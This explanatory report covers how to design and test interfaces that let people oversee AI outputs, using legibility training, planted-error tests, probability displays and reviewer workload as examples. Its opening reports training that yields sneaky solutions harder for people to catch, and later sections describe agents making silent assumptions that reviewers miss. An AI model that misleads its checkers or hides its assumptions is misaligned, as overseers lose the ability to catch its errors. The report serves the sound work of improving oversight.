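People also seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to catch as training went on. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired. If the effect is real, the method produces a model that is good at misleading people, which would be useful for testing overseers but dangerous to deploy.

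The method needs problems with known answers, and Kirchner and colleagues tried it on only one dataset, which was easy. It also needs a checker of the right size. A checker ten thousand times smaller than the large model made training unstable, and one of equal size didn't become harder to fool.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system with small models in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Accuracy was 57.0% before rewriting and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained with a method similar to the original game. They didn't test whether people could check the rewritten solutions more accurately. The rewriting model is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer but not its steps, so a readable solution may not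 show how the solver reached that answer.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably make reasoning easier for weaker models to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the beginnings of reasoning written by 12 larger ones and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to be less helpful (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first, so a capable model can still write reasoning that a weaker one can follow.

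## Choosing and testing a format for an oversight interface

A format only helps with the errors it makes easier to see, so a designer should start from the errors. Suppose an AI model has summarised 12 studies on whether walking programmes lower blood pressure and concluded that they do. A clinic will use the summary to write advice for patients. The overseer is a reviewer with ten minutes to check the summary.

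### From errors to a display

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) sorts the errors in AI summaries of search results into six kinds: inaccurate or unsupported descriptions, guesses, omitted results, wrong identifiers, language and formatting problems, and misleading groupings of results. The reviewer doesn't need to spend time on all of them, since software can check whether a cited study exists and an awkward sentence does little harm. The format should help the reviewer catch errors that could change the clinic's advice and that software often misses.

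| Error | What the reviewer has to do | Display that helps |
|---|---|---|
| The summary gives a fall of 8 points, but the study found 3 | Compare the figure with the source | The quoted passage beside the claim |
| The summary says walking "lowers" blood pressure, but the study found only a correlation | Compare the claim with the study's design | The passage, plus the type of study |
| Two studies that found no effect are missing | Compare the summary with everything the model found | A list of the studies the model found but didn't use |
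| One small study gets most of the space | See all the results together | A table with one row per study |
| The model looked only at people over 60 | Find out what the model decided without asking | A list of assumptions |

Quotations help only with the first two errors.

A second AI model may not notice a missing study either. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that it reported all its measures. Unlike a second model, the software that wrote the blood pressure summary can list the studies it retrieved but left out, though it can't list studies it never found.

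*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of this kind, which marks claims in an AI answer that the source papers don't support and claims in the papers that the answer omits. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text with this display and with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with PaperTrail but changed its text by about the same amount. They were short of time, and their feedback suggests that the extra information cluttered the screen. The amount of editing is a rough measure of reliance, since good text needs little editing, but the result suggests that a more sceptical reviewer won't necessarily check more.

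There is some evidence for listing assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge answers from an agent that browses the web, using three displays:

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Checklist of requirements and list of assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

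Each display had its own three tasks, so the checklist's may have been easier. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that the flowchart did badly because it draws attention to the process.

### What to put one click away

The first screen for the blood pressure reviewer could show the summary, a quotation beside each claim that the conclusion depends on, the list of unused studies and the list of assumptions. The full papers, the table of results and the model's reasoning could be one click away. If the clinic worries most about lopsided emphasis, the table should be on the first screen too. Its cells should link to the papers, because the model can introduce errors when it fills in the table.

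Designers should assume that many reviewers won't click to see more. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some people didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same claim. Anything the reviewer must see to catch a serious error should therefore appear on the first screen.

A second model's verdict is best shown after the reviewer has reached a judgment. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often if they saw it before forming their own. In the Google DeepMind experiment, seeing reasoning along with a verdict also made people much less accurate when the AI was wrong.

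Links to sources may not be enough for a reviewer to catch the overstated finding. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) describes several interfaces that link phrases in a summary to passages in the source. It argues that these interfaces help readers avoid factual errors but don't help them judge how a supported claim relates to its source. Labeling "lowers" as the model's inference rather than the study's conclusion might help the reviewer more than another link.

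### A fair comparison

To test whether the new layout works, the designer needs to compare it with a plain-text version. Both versions should contain the same summary, quotations, unused studies and assumptions, with the plain version listing them at the end. The instructions and time limit should also match.

If people have to click to see the evidence, the designer should store it inside the test rather than link to outside websites. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did this in a fact-checking study to control what people read and to record whether they opened the evidence.

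A test of a format also needs the AI alone as a baseline. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight in which people detect errors from the more demanding case of *synergy*, in which people and AI together do better than either alone. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors may still make the final result worse by rejecting good summaries. *FactReview* (2026) reports that reviewers using its AI system found 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 without it, and took 74.1% less time. Those counts don't show how many of the issues were real, or how many the system would have listed without a reviewer.

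A good test uses natural errors to measure how often reported errors are real, and planted errors to measure what share of errors are found. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers. People examined all 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. Nobody knew how many mistakes the papers contained in total, so the researchers also planted 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60% of them.

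Planted errors can easily be unrealistic. The errors in Litvak's first set were so obvious that the AI systems found nearly all of them, and it is unknown whether those in the final set resemble errors in real papers. For the blood pressure summaries, the designer could collect mistakes that experts have found in earlier summaries and plant similar ones.

The test also needs summaries without planted errors, to measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 45 copies of papers with planted errors and 15 clean copies in each of two fields. A "clean" copy of a real paper may still contain its authors' own mistakes, so someone has to check each complaint before counting it as a false alarm.

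The designer should report the error detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, and record how long each judgment takes. If overseers catch more errors with the new layout but take three minutes longer, readers of plain text might have caught just as many given the same extra time.

The form that reviewers fill in matters too. AI Engineer's *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (2026), a talk by the Duolingo engineer Angel Ortmann Lee, gives an example from an online English exam. Software reported that a test taker was wearing headphones, and a human reviewer had to decide whether to flag the session. If the object was a hearing aid, the reviewer would answer "no", and the system could record a mistake by the detector even though the detector had correctly spotted something that looked like headphones. Lee recommends asking separately whether the detection was right and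 whether there was a violation. The blood pressure form could also ask separately whether the source supports a claim and whether any problem would change the clinic's advice.

Finally, the designer should repeat the test after a few months. Practice can remove a display's advantage, as it seems to have done for evidence in the DeepMind experiments. People who rely on automation for a long time also lose some of the expertise they need to oversee it, according to Mitchell and colleagues.

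### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose that reviewers catch 70% of errors with plain text and the designer hopes for 80% with the new layout. The usual formula for the number of judged errors per format is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For detection rates of 0.70 and 0.80, n is about 293.

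False alarms require a separate sample size calculation. By the same formula, distinguishing a false alarm rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 435 correct summaries per format.

The number of summaries that reviewers must read depends on how common errors are. The last column assumes ten minutes per summary:

| Share of summaries with an error | Summaries per format to get 293 errors | Reading time |
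|---|---|---|
| 50% | 586 | 98 hours |
| 10% | 2,930 | 488 hours |
| 5% | 5,860 | 977 hours |
| 1% | 29,300 | 4,883 hours |

Few organisations can pay for nearly 5,000 hours of reading per format, which is why researchers plant errors.

The figure of 293 holds only if every judgment is independent, but judgments by the same reviewer tend to be alike because some people are more careful than others. If each reviewer judges m errors and the correlation between those judgments is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 850 judged errors per format, or 43 reviewers instead of 15.

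Having every reviewer use both formats, on different summaries and in random order, removes much of the effect of differences between reviewers because each person is compared with themselves. But habits learned with one format may carry over to the other. The designer should also use many different errors. If all the reviewers judge the same five, the result may depend more on those errors than on the format.

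### How planted errors change what reviewers expect

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as they did in the CV experiment by Braun and colleagues. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*.

Even the mix of practice items has this effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 users of an app for labelling medical images looked for cancerous blood cells. Users learned the right answer for a third of the images. The researchers varied only the share of these that were cancerous, setting it at either 20% or 50%. In every condition, 20% of the other images were cancerous.

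When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, users missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the other images and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy ones. When the share was 50%, the feedback lowered their threshold for calling a cell cancerous, so they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, even though the images they were judging were no different.

A comparison of two formats can still be valid if both are tested with the same share of planted errors, since any bias from that share applies to both. However, the measured catch rates don't carry over to normal work, and accuracy might fall more with one format than the other when errors are rare. A practical compromise is to compare formats with many planted errors, then plant a few in the reviewer's normal work to see how many they catch. Someone must keep a record of the planted errors and remove them before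 the clinic uses the summaries.

Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, only 10% of the cells in some rounds were cancerous, and students missed 51% of these on average. Majority votes did even worse than individuals, because when most people make the same mistake, those who got it right are outvoted.

Asking people for probabilities worked better than asking for a yes or no. In the field experiment, with 20% of feedback images cancerous, the majority vote of nine people missed about 28% of cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities, the researchers could use the images with known answers to measure how much too low the probabilities were and adjust the rest. After adjustments to both individual and group judgments, groups of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with false alarms on about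 3% of healthy ones. An organisation that already plants known errors could use its reviewers' answers on them to make the same kind of adjustment.

### Predicting the best way to show an AI's probability

Testing every possible display is impractical, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) describes a way to predict the results. It considers an AI that gives the probability, x, that a statement is true. A designer could show people the exact probability, a rough version or nothing, and could let the AI decide some cases alone. The method predicts the accuracy of all these options from a single curve, V(x), which is people's accuracy when they see the probability x. The curve is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the designer needs no other information about how people behave.

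The designer first measures V(x) by showing people exact probabilities, then uses it in two ways:

- **Deciding who judges.** If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following them gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Where V(x) is lower than this, people make the result worse and the AI should decide alone.
- **Deciding how much to show.** A rough label lumps several probabilities together, so people respond to their average. If V curves upwards, like a U, accuracy at the average is lower than the average of the accuracies, so exact probabilities work better.

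In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with help from GPT-4o and the option of searching the web. Their accuracy formed a rough U-shape when plotted against the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When that estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

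In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five policies:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
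| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone scored 73.3%. All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured result, even though three of the policies showed people different information from the first stage. Two of the misses were still unlikely to be due to chance. One was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people.

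Showing three probability levels worked as well as showing exact probabilities, so a simple display may be enough. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing its probability on the others made no measurable difference. People did take the AI into account, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. But they trusted their own research too much, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

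The method assumes that people respond only to the probability, not to how the display words or draws it, and the experiment presented every signal as a number to keep that assumption reasonable. The method can therefore help a designer decide how much of an AI's assessment to show, but not whether to show it as a number, a colour or a sentence. To choose between formats, the designer would have to measure a separate curve for each one. Estimating accuracy at one probability to within 3 percentage points takes about 900 judgments, so measuring ten probability levels would take about 9,000 per format.

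V(x) also measures overall accuracy, which can hide missed errors. Agarwal and colleagues note that a designer can use another goal instead, such as a score that penalises misses more heavily. But the AI's probabilities must still be accurate because, as in the DeepMind experiment, nobody checks its confident mistakes.

In an August 2026 revision, the researchers combined the 2024 curve with assessments by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol using web search. Sol alone scored 86.4%. The researchers predict 86.7% if people decide only the 13.9% of cases where people should beat the AI, and 83.0% if people decide every case while seeing the AI's probability. These predictions may not hold, because people may respond differently to a model they know is better. The answer key was also becoming a problem, since 12 of the 20 supposed Sol errors they examined were due to a wrong or ambiguous label. A designer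 who tests reviewers on a strong model's output should check the answer key first.

### Changing the instructions instead

A designer may not need a new display. The AI Engineer talk describes an experiment with the people who review recordings of Duolingo's English exam for cheating. Duolingo published it in October 2025 as *When Machines Mislead*. One of the company's detectors flags *copy-typing*, in which a test taker types out text they are reading instead of composing an answer. The researchers took old sessions without any cheating, attached fabricated alerts to particular moments and gave the sessions to reviewers as ordinary work. The reviewers scored above 90% on their regular accuracy checks but upheld half of the fabricated alerts.

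The team then changed the guidelines but kept the same detector and interface. Under the new guidelines, an alert was only preliminary, the reviewer made the final decision, and upholding an alert required independent evidence from the video.

| | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.34 | 1.68 |
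| c (calculated) | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Reviewers needed less suspicion to reject an alert, and also seem to have become somewhat better at telling fabricated alerts from genuine ones. But the paper compares two successive studies, and reviewers were not randomly assigned to the guidelines, so practice or differences between the studies could explain part of the change.

Whether the new guidelines are better depends on how many alerts are false. If 100 of every 1,000 alerts are false and these rates hold, reviewers would reject 21 more false alerts and 36 more genuine ones. The new guidelines could still be better, since someone falsely accused can lose a university place or a visa. The detector's own false alerts may be harder to reject than fabricated ones, because something about the person's typing must have triggered them.

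For the blood pressure summaries, the equivalent instruction would be "approve a claim only after finding support for it in the study". Adding this instruction takes almost no effort, so a designer should test it with plain text before building anything.

### Workload and the limits of a display

A better display helps little if the reviewer can check only a small share of the outputs. Suppose the clinic receives 200 summaries a day and has one reviewer, who checks 42 of them at random in seven hours. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors in those 42 catches about 15% of all errors. A new layout that raises detection to 80% would increase that to about 17%. If a monitor instead picked out 42 summaries containing half of all errors, the reviewer would catch 35% of all errors with the old layout.

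Reviewers may also dislike checking everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops where psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade badly. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other reviewers. Meeting these preferences might keep reviewers motivated, but the workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught, so they don't show what makes reviewers accurate.

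Supervising an agent is harder, because there are many more actions to check and some can't be undone. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which users who keep receiving requests for permission stop reading them. Their position paper recommends deliberate pauses at important moments, rotating overseers between tasks, and training them to recognise fatigue, but it doesn't test these remedies. In the AI Engineer talk, Lee points out that a developer who instead receives one huge set of code changes at the end may also approve it unread. Lee suggests dividing the work into manageable steps and showing the agent's assumptions before it acts on them.

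People easily miss an agent's assumptions once the work is finished. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people use an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three people noticed. Only two noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

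The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.
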